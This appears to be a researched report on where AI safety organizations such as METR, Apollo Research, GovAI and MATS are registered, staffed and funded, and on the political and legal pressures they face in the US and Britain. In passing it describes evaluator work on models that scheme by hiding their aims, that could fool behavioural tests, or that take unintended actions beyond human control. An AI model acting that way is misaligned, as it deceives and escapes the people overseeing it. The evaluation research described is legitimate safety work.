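# Where AI safety nonprofits and evaluators locate, and whether political risk drives the choice

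## Independent AI safety organizations and what it means to be based somewhere

Independent AI safety organizations study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence from outside the companies that build it. Some, called evaluators, test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Others do policy research or train people who want to enter the field. Most are small, and most began as nonprofits. All have less influence than the few companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

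An AI safety organization has to register under some country's law, find offices, hire people and raise money, and each of these steps gives a government some power over it. Political risk is the chance that a government or politician's action, or a change of government, damages an organization's work. Safety organizations might spread across several countries, accepting some disadvantages now to limit the damage if one government turned against them. Or they may go where the researchers, donors, AI companies and officials already are. Telling these explanations apart requires care with the word "based", because an organization can be registered in one country, have its offices in another and get its money from a third.

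### The organizations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and was becoming a separate organization at the end of 2023. METR studies AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its tests have ranged from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, its staff have looked at whether an agent might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions.

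Apollo Research, a narrower evaluator, launched in London in 2023 with a team of eight. Its one main worry was that a model might look well behaved while hiding its own aims, which the field now calls scheming. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release in 2024. The timeline in *About Apollo* ends with a 2026 pilot in which six Apollo staff work within OpenAI for four months. This is an early form of embedded evaluation, in which outside testers work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

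GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a policy think tank that began at Yale University in 2016. Testing models is not its main work. *GovAI in Washington, DC* (GovAI, 2026) lists recent research on AI and American jobs, the economics of data centres, and the chance that AI could enable attacks on the US power grid. GovAI also runs fellowships for people seeking careers in AI policy. MATS is a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, so it supplies many of the other organizations' hires.

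The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does much the same work as independent evaluators, but it is a publicly funded British government body overseen by officials, so it does not choose its country. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its staff at roughly 100, drawn from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, and reports that they found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Ministers can also reorganize the government around the institute. It describes itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the British government has since abolished. The government's page on the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* gives 2026 as the department's last year and lists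 its responsibilities as divided among two other ministries and the Cabinet Office.

### What an evaluator does and needs

An evaluation begins with model access, meaning permission and the technical means to test a model, often before its release. The evaluator writes tasks designed to reveal a particular ability or tendency, runs the model on them, and examines its behavior. Direct tests are sometimes impractical or unsafe. Apollo's founders proposed in 2023 to break deception into parts and test each separately: whether a model has goals, whether it reasons about means to an end, and whether it understands its own situation. They compared this to checking whether someone has enough uranium for a bomb without checking whether they can build one. The evaluator then reports to the company, the public, or both. UK AISI shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and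 reports back.

An evaluator needs staff, money, model access and an audience. Staff are scarce, since the same people could work for an AI company. Money is less of an obstacle for the established groups than it was. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a database for grantmakers, shows METR with revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million in 2025. Companies can withdraw access to their models, and evaluators want more access as models improve. Apollo's founders expected that sufficiently capable models would fool every test of outward behaviour, so evaluators would need some "white box" access to see the model's internal workings. Evaluators need an audience because a finding about a dangerous model does little good unless a company, a regulator or the public acts on it.

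These needs are best met in different places. The companies and many of the researchers are around San Francisco, officials are in capital cities, and donors can be anywhere, although the largest are American.

### Five layers of location

An organization's legal seat is the country, and in the United States the state, whose law governs its registration. Authorities there can examine its accounts, penalize it or, in extreme cases, dissolve it. How easily they can do so depends on its legal form. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the US tax code, is a charity exempt from federal income tax, and American donors can deduct their gifts to it. Because the exemption is valuable, it gives the government leverage over the charity. The Internal Revenue Service can audit the charity or revoke its status, and state attorneys general police the use of charitable assets.

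Some projects operate through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that legally houses them and receives their donations. They avoid setting up their own charity, but if the sponsor loses its tax exemption, their donors lose their deduction too. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It can sell shares to investors and has no charitable exemption to lose. British nonprofits often use the private company limited by guarantee, which has no shares. Its members promise to pay a fixed sum, commonly as little as £1, if the company fails, and they can normally appoint and remove its directors. The members therefore control the company, even if they are in another country.

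An operating site is a place where staff work, wherever the organization has its legal seat. The host government decides who may enter the country to work there. Its police can search the office, and its courts can order staff to give evidence. An organization can open such a site without changing its legal seat, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in San Francisco. Its *Announcing our San Francisco office* listed hiring and closer work with its American counterpart among the reasons. The office made some British public servants subject to American immigration law.

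Donors' tax laws affect how an organization is set up. American tax law generally allows a deduction only for gifts to charities organized in the United States, so a London research group that wants American donations has a strong reason to create an American charity or work through an existing one. When Apollo Research still had a fiscal sponsor, it gave donors in the United States, Germany, Britain and Canada four separate ways to donate, each suited to the donor's own tax system.

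Much of the money comes from one source. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, of which some $20 million came from Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, or from Good Ventures, the foundation closely tied to it. A US administration that wanted to hurt several safety organizations at once could start by targeting the funder, without acting against the organizations directly. Governments also fund safety organizations and can stop doing so. METR has received funding from UK AISI, and the European AI Office, which oversees advanced models for the European Union, pays it a modest amount for technical help.

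Changing offices does not change an employee's nationality. A foreign employee depends on the host country's visa rules and sometimes on the goodwill of the government that issued their passport. Under US export controls, showing restricted technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Safety organizations take such rules into account. GovAI's July 2026 privacy notice, for example, lists sanctions and export-control screening among its checks for certain roles (GovAI, 2026). Opening an office abroad helps a foreign researcher in the American office only if that person can transfer.

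An evaluator has no general right to test an unreleased model. It needs permission from the company, which is subject to the governments of the countries where it operates. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind, though headquartered in London, has an American parent. The US government can therefore in principle limit an evaluator's access by restricting what these companies may share, even if the evaluator moves to another country. The British government has some influence over DeepMind but very little over the other two.

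### GovAI: an American parent with an English subsidiary

GovAI's legal parent is the Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., a US 501(c)(3). Its English subsidiary, a company limited by guarantee, has the same name without the "Inc." People often call GovAI British or UK-based, which is fair for the daily work of many of its staff. In its privacy notice, GovAI describes itself as "based in the United Kingdom and the United States."

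GovAI's addresses show how little an address can reveal about where an organization works. The parent's registered office is a suite in Newark, Delaware, which suggests that it is registered in that state. Charity Navigator's *Centre for the Governance of AI Inc* lists the same charity in New York. The English company's registered office is at 20 Old Bailey in London. GovAI has recently put staff in Washington, which is not on its charity records and where it previously had no permanent presence. Its US policy research team had five members in November 2026.

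In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz attacked GovAI in a letter that treated it as a foreign organization. Companies House's *Company Overview for Centre for the Governance of AI (15883729)*, the entry in the official British register, gives 7 August 2024 as the date of incorporation. GovAI's English company is therefore about three months older than the letter and cannot have been a reaction to it. It may have been a precaution against something vaguer, though nothing in the register suggests so. The entry classes the company as "non-trading", so the date also does not show when staff joined its payroll.

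The American parent's date of registration is less clear, since neither GovAI's privacy notice nor its Washington announcement gives one. Neither possibility supports the idea of flight. If the parent also predates November 2024, the whole structure was in place before the attack. If it came later, GovAI responded to an accusation of foreignness by putting an American charity on top, which gave the US government more power over it.

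The other layers are mostly American too. A list of Open Philanthropy grants includes four to GovAI from November 2024 and February 2025, totaling about $4.4 million. Model access matters less to GovAI than to an evaluator, because most policy research does not require an unreleased model. GovAI needs officials who will read its work, and it has said it expects the next few years to be critical for US policy.

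### Apollo Research: London staff under American law

Apollo's founders announced a London organization in 2023, but it first operated legally under Rethink Priorities, a US charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor. Donors gave to Rethink Priorities and earmarked the money for Apollo, and the charity assigned Apollo the full amount. The founders planned to leave the sponsorship after six to twelve months but had not chosen a legal form. They were already considering a public benefit corporation, though they were uneasy about the incentives that profit would bring.

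After more than two years with its sponsor, Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was leaving to become a PBC, mainly because it doubted that a nonprofit could grow fast enough to meet demand for its work. Money given for charity cannot simply pass to a company with shareholders, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to keep, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Investors led by the venture fund 50Y supplied seed capital. One of the three board seats belongs to a "mission director", Daniel Kokotajlo, who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

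This change barely affected Apollo's legal location, since it went from an American charity to an American type of company. Apollo did not name the state of registration in its announcement. Delaware is the usual choice, but it would be only a guess here. Apollo could have made a British company the centre of the organization when most of its people were in London, but it chose an American form.

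Customers of Watcher, Apollo's tool for monitoring AI coding agents, sign a contract with an English company, Apollo Research AI Ltd. Apollo's terms of service list it as company number 15289159, registered in England and Wales, with an address at 7 Bell Yard in London and a telephone number with a California area code. The terms do not state who owns the company, though it is most likely a subsidiary of the PBC. Companies House issues company numbers roughly in sequence, and this one is lower than GovAI's, which dates from August 2024. The English company must therefore be older than the PBC and have existed while Apollo was still a sponsored project.

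Most of the staff remained in Europe. In a job advertisement from the middle of 2026, Apollo Research counted about 35 people in London and elsewhere in Europe. The new San Francisco office had three, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), and a Washington office was due to open in June. Early funding was American. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 to start the organization and followed with $2,178,700 for general support. So for most of its life Apollo had its office in Britain, but its legal status, its donors and its best-known source of models, OpenAI, were American. A hostile British government could have closed the office, but a hostile American government could have reached the other three.

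### METR: almost everything in one country

METR is the simplest case of the three. Its legal entity, Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc, is a US 501(c)(3). Impala lists METR's headquarters in Covina, a suburb of Los Angeles several hundred miles from Berkeley, but this is probably just an address for official mail. METR's job listings (METR, 2026) give the place of work as Berkeley, in the offices of Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety groups. In August 2026, METR still wanted technical staff there three to five days a week.

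METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. These companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units used to measure a model's use. METR takes no money from them and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funding is therefore independent of the AI companies, but it depends wholly on them for access, as any evaluator of unreleased models must.

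METR's few foreign ties bring money and people into the US. British and European public bodies pay for some of its work, and it can sponsor US visas for recruits from abroad. If METR's leaders feared the US government enough to make sacrifices for protection, one would expect them to have changed this structure. This is only weak evidence that they aren't afraid, because they may think the disadvantages of leaving Berkeley are too great.

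### The organizations by layer

MATS resembles GovAI. It once had a fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and is now its own 501(c)(3), with an English company limited by guarantee whose only member is the American charity. The English company's number, 17234700, is about 1.35 million higher than GovAI's. The British register adds fewer than a million companies a year, so MATS must have set up the company after the Cruz letter. It is the only English company considered here whose timing would fit a hedge against American politics, but the timing would fit ordinary growth just as well, since MATS already had researchers in London.

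| Organization | Legal seat | Operating sites | Money | Staff nationality | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US 501(c)(3) | Berkeley | Mostly American donors; some British and EU public money | Includes foreign recruits who need US visas | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon |
| Apollo Research | US PBC, state not announced; also an English company | London, San Francisco, Washington | American grants, then investors and customers | Team largely built in Europe; sponsors visas | OpenAI and other leading AI companies |
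| GovAI | US 501(c)(3) with an English subsidiary | London, Washington | Large American grants | Screens some recruits for sanctions and export control | Little needed for policy research |
| MATS | US 501(c)(3) with an English subsidiary | Berkeley, London | About 96% of 2025 cash gifts from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | No breakdown given | Credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| UK AISI | Part of the British government | London, San Francisco | British public funds | Many recruits from British agencies | Anthropic, Google and other leading AI companies |

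All four independent organizations are legally based in the United States, and most of the money and models in the table are American too. Britain appears mainly as a place where people work. A London office would therefore do little to protect an organization that mainly feared the US government, and an organization that feared the British government would have little to lose there beyond office space and staff. Did fear of a hostile government lead anyone to choose any part of this pattern, or do the supply of researchers, donors' habits, proximity to AI companies and the wish to be heard by officials explain it?

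## Political threats to safety organizations and how far they have gone

Fear of a hostile government can explain where safety organizations locate only if the threat is real. Governments can damage a nonprofit in several ways, each affecting a different aspect of its location. A threat may stop at criticism, or it may become a formal request, in which a politician asks an agency to investigate or asks the organization for documents. The next stage is a legal order, such as a subpoena or a visa ban, and the last is an actual loss of status, money or staff.

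### How governments can damage a nonprofit

An American charity's most obvious weak point is its tax exemption. Before revoking it, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) normally has to examine the charity's conduct, and the charity can appeal within the agency and then in court. A charity that loses its exemption can keep operating, but donors can no longer deduct their gifts, and private foundations have to supervise any grant to it much more closely. If the government designates a charity as a terrorist organization, it loses its exemption immediately. None of this can affect Apollo Research, which has given up the charitable form, or a company that exists only in England.

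Federal law gives charities some protection from politicians. Democratic senators Wyden and Warnock (2026) cite section 7217 of the tax code, which bars senior executive officials from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. A wilful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison. The ban does not cover members of Congress, who make such requests openly.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who act politically for foreign principals to register with the Justice Department and report their activities and income. Wilful failure to register is a crime. Registered agents can still lobby, but people in Washington could easily dismiss research from a think tank that had to call itself a foreign agent. FARA is most burdensome for organizations legally based abroad or with offices there.

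Any member of Congress can write to an organization and ask for documents. Only committees can compel an answer, and the majority party usually controls their subpoenas. Even a voluntary request takes up lawyers' time and may make private emails public. Congress has much less power over a British citizen in London than over an employee in Berkeley, so this threat depends mainly on where an organization operates.

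The United States can impose sanctions and visa bans on individuals. Sanctions freeze a target's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it, and banks and software suppliers in other countries often stop serving the target too. In September 2025 the State Department sanctioned three Palestinian human rights groups that had helped the International Criminal Court. A visa ban only keeps a foreigner out of the United States, so for visa bans, staff nationality matters more than where the employer is registered.

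A government can also frighten donors. A September 2025 presidential memorandum, NSPM-7, told the IRS and other agencies to pursue the financial networks behind what it called domestic terrorism. Wyden and Warnock object that it treats opinions such as "anti-capitalism" as warning signs, and write that IRS criminal investigators are now working with the FBI to scrutinize nonprofits. Such pressure on Coefficient Giving would affect even safety organizations in London that depend on its grants.

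Public campaigns can do damage without legal power if donors, AI companies or officials respond to them, and moving abroad offers little defence. Evaluators face a further danger because governments can restrict the models they test. In June 2026, US government action took two leading American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

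### The Cruz letter

The clearest threat to an AI safety organization so far came in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland dated 21 November 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and then the senior minority member of the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that European governments had regulated American technology companies in Europe and were now trying to regulate them inside the United States (Cruz, 2024). He was responding to a San Francisco conference on safety frameworks for advanced AI, which GovAI was hosting that week with the UK's AI Safety Institute. GovAI was the only organization Cruz named as having failed to register under FARA.

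A person has to register under FARA if they act for a foreign principal and do certain things for it inside the United States, which include trying to influence officials or the public on policy. Acting for a foreign principal means acting at its order or request, under its direction or control, or under the control of someone whom a foreign principal directs or largely pays for.

A foreign principal can be any organization formed under foreign law or with its principal place of business abroad, not only a government. A London think tank is therefore a foreign principal, and the people it sends to Washington may be its agents. An American think tank that makes the same argument with American money has no foreign principal and does not need to register. Incorporating in the United States does not completely solve the problem, because an organization run from London could still have its principal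 place of business in Britain.

Cruz had plenty of evidence that GovAI was politically active. It had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and met policymakers in Washington, and its annual report listed much of this. Cruz also thought GovAI had helped shape federal draft guidance on misuse of AI models. FARA exempts purely academic work, but Cruz pointed to a 2023 Justice Department opinion that an organization loses the exemption if it engages in any political activity. If that is right, few policy institutes could rely on the exemption.

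To show that GovAI was foreign, Cruz wrote that its director lived in Britain, that most of its officers and board members were foreign citizens, and that its American branch was a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office. His evidence about the board was the Companies House entry for GovAI's English company. If GovAI had set up that company as protection from American politics, it instead gave Cruz evidence that GovAI was foreign. His footnotes cite that entry and a Massachusetts record for the American corporation, both last viewed on 10 October 2024, so GovAI did not create either company in response to the letter.

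The argument was weaker on the second condition. Cruz called GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent" and concluded that it should register, but FARA requires agents, not principals, to register. *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, offered a more coherent version, in which the American branch was the agent and the foreigners who ran GovAI controlled that branch. Cruz might also have argued that GovAI worked for the British government, but the letter mentions only a shared conference and research collaborations, neither of which amounts to direction or control.

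Cruz asked for three sets of documents by 12 December: any registration by GovAI, the Justice Department's correspondence with GovAI about FARA, and the department's communications with GovAI or foreign counterparts under an initiative on AI and justice. GovAI's spokesperson told Reuters that GovAI was a "strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). The Wiley Rein lawyers expected that the department might look harder at foreign-funded AI groups in 2025.

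There is no public sign that it did so in GovAI's case. *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's list of such inquiries since 2018, gives no outcome for the letter. In early 2025 Cruz became chairman of the committee and a Republican took over the Justice Department, so a determined effort would have been easier. But in February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage. A public conference plainly does not fit that description, though civil enforcement remained possible.

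Other groups could still face a similar accusation. Apollo Research, which has most of its staff in London and planned a Washington office, could face one if its employees lobbied there. METR is less exposed because it is more clearly American, although critics might point to its British and European public funding. That funding would matter under FARA only if a foreign body directed METR's political work in the United States or paid for a major part of it.

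### Congress and the IRS

Being based in the United States does not protect a nonprofit from a congressional inquiry. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that works on data protection. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he demanded information about the Forum's grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. He accused it of using federal money to promote left-wing state AI laws, including an early version of a Texas bill. He also pointed out that the Forum had retitled an old press release to remove a reference to President Biden's order on AI, which Trump had since rescinded.

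The month before, the Forum had withdrawn its support for a network of state lawmakers, saying that misperceptions about the network might harm the Forum's wider mission. Cruz suspected that Trump's orders were the real reason. If so, the Forum changed its work before anyone took formal action against it. The Forum does not test models or study loss of control, and it was vulnerable because of its federal money, which most AI safety nonprofits do not have.

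In 2026 Republicans turned their attention to groups that oppose AI data centres. In June Senator Cotton of Arkansas asked the Justice Department to investigate nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai whom he linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Cotton, 2026). In September two House committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the IRS to look into the opposition's funding (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). They also sent their request to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smith, 2026, *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push*). Chinese influence cannot fully explain the opposition, since Republicans lead 55% of it, according to *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026).

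These requests only marginally concern AI safety groups, but their scope is loosely defined. Cotton cited as further evidence a Senate panel on AI as an "existential threat", at which two of the four speakers had Chinese government affiliations. Gooden (2026) and five other House members asked the Justice Department to consider whether organizations that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. That wording would cover the many safety researchers who write about export controls on chips, even though they usually support the controls and so are unlikely to be agents of China.

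Letters like these often bring no further action. ICNL lists many from members of both parties, and Cotton complained that nobody in Singham's network had yet been charged under FARA despite several earlier requests. A few weeks later, however, Gooden's group cited news reports of a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding, so a politician's letter may be the first sign of a serious case.

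The threat to tax exemptions grew more concrete in late summer 2026. On 2 September, Wyden and Warnock wrote to the Treasury about a New York Post report that officials there were preparing a "blueprint" for revoking exemptions, ideally before the midterm elections. The reported targets included the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center. *House Republicans press IRS to strip Middle East Children's Alliance* (Mizell, 2026) reports that the House Ways and Means Committee urged the IRS later that month to revoke the group's exemption over alleged ties to a designated terrorist group. No AI safety organization is among these targets. The head of the IRS testified earlier in 2026 that the agency had never acted on Trump's public criticism of opponents, but that does not rule out its doing so in the future.

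### The campaign against METR

METR became a public target in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned on 8 September with a warning about AI that spread widely. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that the leading AI companies admit embedded evaluators, and gave METR as an example. By 15 September the New York Post had mocked METR's staff as woke elitists in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026). The Washington Examiner then ran *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), about the funding of organizations that warn about AI.

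Government officials joined in, though they usually targeted effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence to do the most good and that helped fund AI safety. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organizations that promote regulation. These attacks rested on the argument that strict rules would let China overtake the United States in AI.

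The critics' case about partisanship deserves a fair hearing because an evaluator with an employee's access to the most powerful AI systems would have a kind of public authority, and people of all political views have to be able to trust it. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists were left-leaning. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares safety evaluators to the experts who once advised social media companies on disinformation, and objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders.

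The survey covered a movement rather than METR's employees, and evaluators' views on immigration have little bearing on how they judge whether a model can complete a programming task. Those views might matter more if evaluators had to decide how much risk the public should accept. The Foundation also complains that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets over half its money from the federal government. While Trump is president, that funding is hardly evidence that RAND opposes the administration.

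Bass (2026), a commentator on X, made the most ambitious argument about funding and called for a congressional investigation. By Bass's calculation, Good Ventures' Anthropic shares rose in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Good Ventures funds much of AI safety, so Bass concluded that METR and similar groups have a strong financial interest in Anthropic's survival, and even that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. METR takes no money from Anthropic, so the payroll claim is wrong. An indirect conflict of interest is more plausible, at least for groups such as MATS, which gets nearly all its donations from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. A foundation may value honest criticism of a company it owns shares in, but outsiders cannot be sure that it always will.

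Some of the criticism was nonpartisan. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, made a similar complaint about the effective altruism movement as a whole. Such critics want stronger oversight of AI companies, whereas Sacks wants less regulation.

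*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), one of two replies that appeared that autumn, collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including one aimed at METR. All nine rose sharply after Coxon's resignation. Accounts connected to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups did much to spread them. Johnston conceded that AI safety groups are themselves well funded and that some prolific critics had no known industry ties. The study cannot show whether the criticisms were correct, since that doesn't depend on who pays to promote them. It also cannot show how much of the hostility was spontaneous, because it began from keyword searches and accounts already promoting the attacks.

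The second reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI at 10% or higher. This is good evidence against the idea that AI companies invented the danger, but it does not settle whether METR is independent enough to judge Anthropic.

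METR kept its access despite the campaign. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had brought six METR employees into its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### OpenAI's subpoenas and the visa bans

The most intrusive legal demands on AI safety groups came from an AI company, OpenAI. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation, and The Midas Project, a small watchdog. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Encode and The Midas Project both denied taking his money. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so OpenAI had some reason to ask. But Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI also demanded Encode's communications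 about a California AI safety bill.

A subpoena carries a court's authority even when a private company's lawyers issue it. The Midas Project's founder said insurers refused to cover the group after the subpoena, which is a serious problem for a tiny organization. No government had decided to punish these nonprofits, so escaping a hostile administration would not have been a reason to move. Being abroad might still have helped a little, because an American litigant has to use slower international procedures to get documents from an organization in London.

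The State Department went further against a different set of nonprofits. On 23 December 2025 it announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. The others ran nonprofits: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

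Ahmed, who was British but lived legally in the United States, had the most to lose because deportation would have meant separation from home and family, whereas someone living in London would have lost only the right to visit. Two days after the announcement, a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting Ahmed. The case is relevant to AI safety because the Foundation for Freedom Online explicitly likens safety evaluators to the anti-disinformation field, but nobody in the US government is known to have proposed such bans for evaluators.

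### What a British government could do

British law gives ministers and regulators some of the same tools. A registered charity may campaign for a change in the law if that serves its charitable purpose, but it cannot support a political party or exist mainly to pursue a political aim. The Charity Commission can open an inquiry, freeze a charity's bank accounts and remove its trustees. An English company that never registers as a charity avoids these rules but does not get charitable tax relief.

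Groups that spend more than £10,000 on campaigning to influence voters before a general election must notify the Electoral Commission. A foreign group that is not eligible to notify can spend only £700, so an English subsidiary is useful to foreign groups that want to campaign in British elections. The Home Office can refuse entry to foreigners whose presence it considers harmful to the public good.

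Britain's nearest equivalent of FARA is the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, in force since July 2025. For most countries, the scheme covers political work only if a foreign state or its ruling party directs it. A London institute with a grant from a private American foundation normally has nothing to register. Under FARA, by contrast, an institute can count as a foreign principal simply because it is based in Britain. For a policy group that lobbies in both capitals, the foreign-agent rules favour being based in America. No British government is known to have used any of these powers against an AI safety organization.

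### How far the threats have gone

As of early December 2026, no AI safety organization was known to have lost its legal status, its funds or an employee to state action in the United States or Britain. Public records might not show a donor who quietly withdrew or a recruit who decided not to apply for an American visa, but a revoked tax exemption or a FARA charge would be hard to hide.

| Case | Who acted | What it threatened | Furthest known step |
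|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI and FARA, 2024 | A minority senator | Reputation and lobbying, through its British ties | Formal request |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | A Senate committee chairman | Federal grants | Formal request |
| OpenAI's critics, 2025 | A private company | Confidential documents | Legal order; The Midas Project reported losing access to insurance |
| Anti-disinformation leaders, 2025 | State Department | Entry to or residence in the US | Legal order and loss of entry for some |
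| Opponents of data centres, 2026 | Members of Congress | Tax exemptions and donors | Formal requests; reported grand jury inquiry into Singham's funding |
| Left-leaning charities, 2026 | Treasury officials, by press accounts | Tax exemptions | Reported plan |
| METR and its allies, 2026 | Media and online critics, with officials attacking effective altruism | Reputation and model access | Criticism |

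Government evaluators have had less protection than independent ones. In November 2026, the US government's AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, was the subject of a dispute over White House control. Its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House has no line of command over METR or GovAI.

### After the November 2026 midterms

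Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control of the committees, including their subpoena power, on 3 January 2027. Cruz, Smith and Moolenaar will then lose their chairmanships. A change of control can end an inquiry. ICNL records that a House investigation of environmental groups under FARA, begun in 2018, stopped when Democrats took over the committee in 2019. Republicans can still write letters to agencies from the minority, as Cruz did in 2024.

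The new majority has other priorities. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects plans for investigations, including of the chipmaker Nvidia and of the Commerce Department's handling of export controls. Committees that investigate AI companies might want evidence from evaluators, which would bring the evaluators work and some unwelcome publicity. The committees could also question Treasury officials about the reported blueprint for revoking tax exemptions.

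But Congress cannot run the IRS, and the administration has shown little deference to its new opponents. In early November a US attorney in Texas posted a letter on X that purported to open an investigation of Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, for conducting a congressional inquiry. Blumenthal, who is due to chair the Senate's main investigations subcommittee, rejected the threat as baseless and told the attorney to preserve all records (Blumenthal 2026). A charity with foreign employees has fewer means of defending itself than a senator, and agencies that answer to Trump will control its tax exemption and its employees' visas until January 2029.

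## US control over who may test frontier models

The Commerce Department also answers to Trump, and it can hurt an evaluator without affecting its tax exemption or its employees' visas. In June 2026 it used export law to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most capable, or "frontier," models. In September the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from British government testers until American agencies had reviewed the models. Both actions treated foreigners worse than Americans. Neither targeted a private evaluator, but evaluators depend on access to models.

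### How access can count as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology and source code as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exclude green-card holders, naturalized citizens, refugees and people with asylum from the definition of a foreign person. People on work or student visas are covered. The definition also includes entities not incorporated in the United States, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

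A person's status under these rules stays the same when they travel. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain, who counts as British even when visiting Germany or the United States. A similar rule, the "deemed reexport", covers releases abroad. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) describes it as a release to someone from a third country. If a London office shared controlled American technology with an Indian colleague on a temporary British visa, it could be re-exporting it to India. Nationality and residence status can therefore matter more than the office's address.

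Lawyers disagree about whether using an AI model over the internet involves any release of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it probably does not. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone who types a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training. The government could reply that a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a rival on the answers, a process called distillation. But engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

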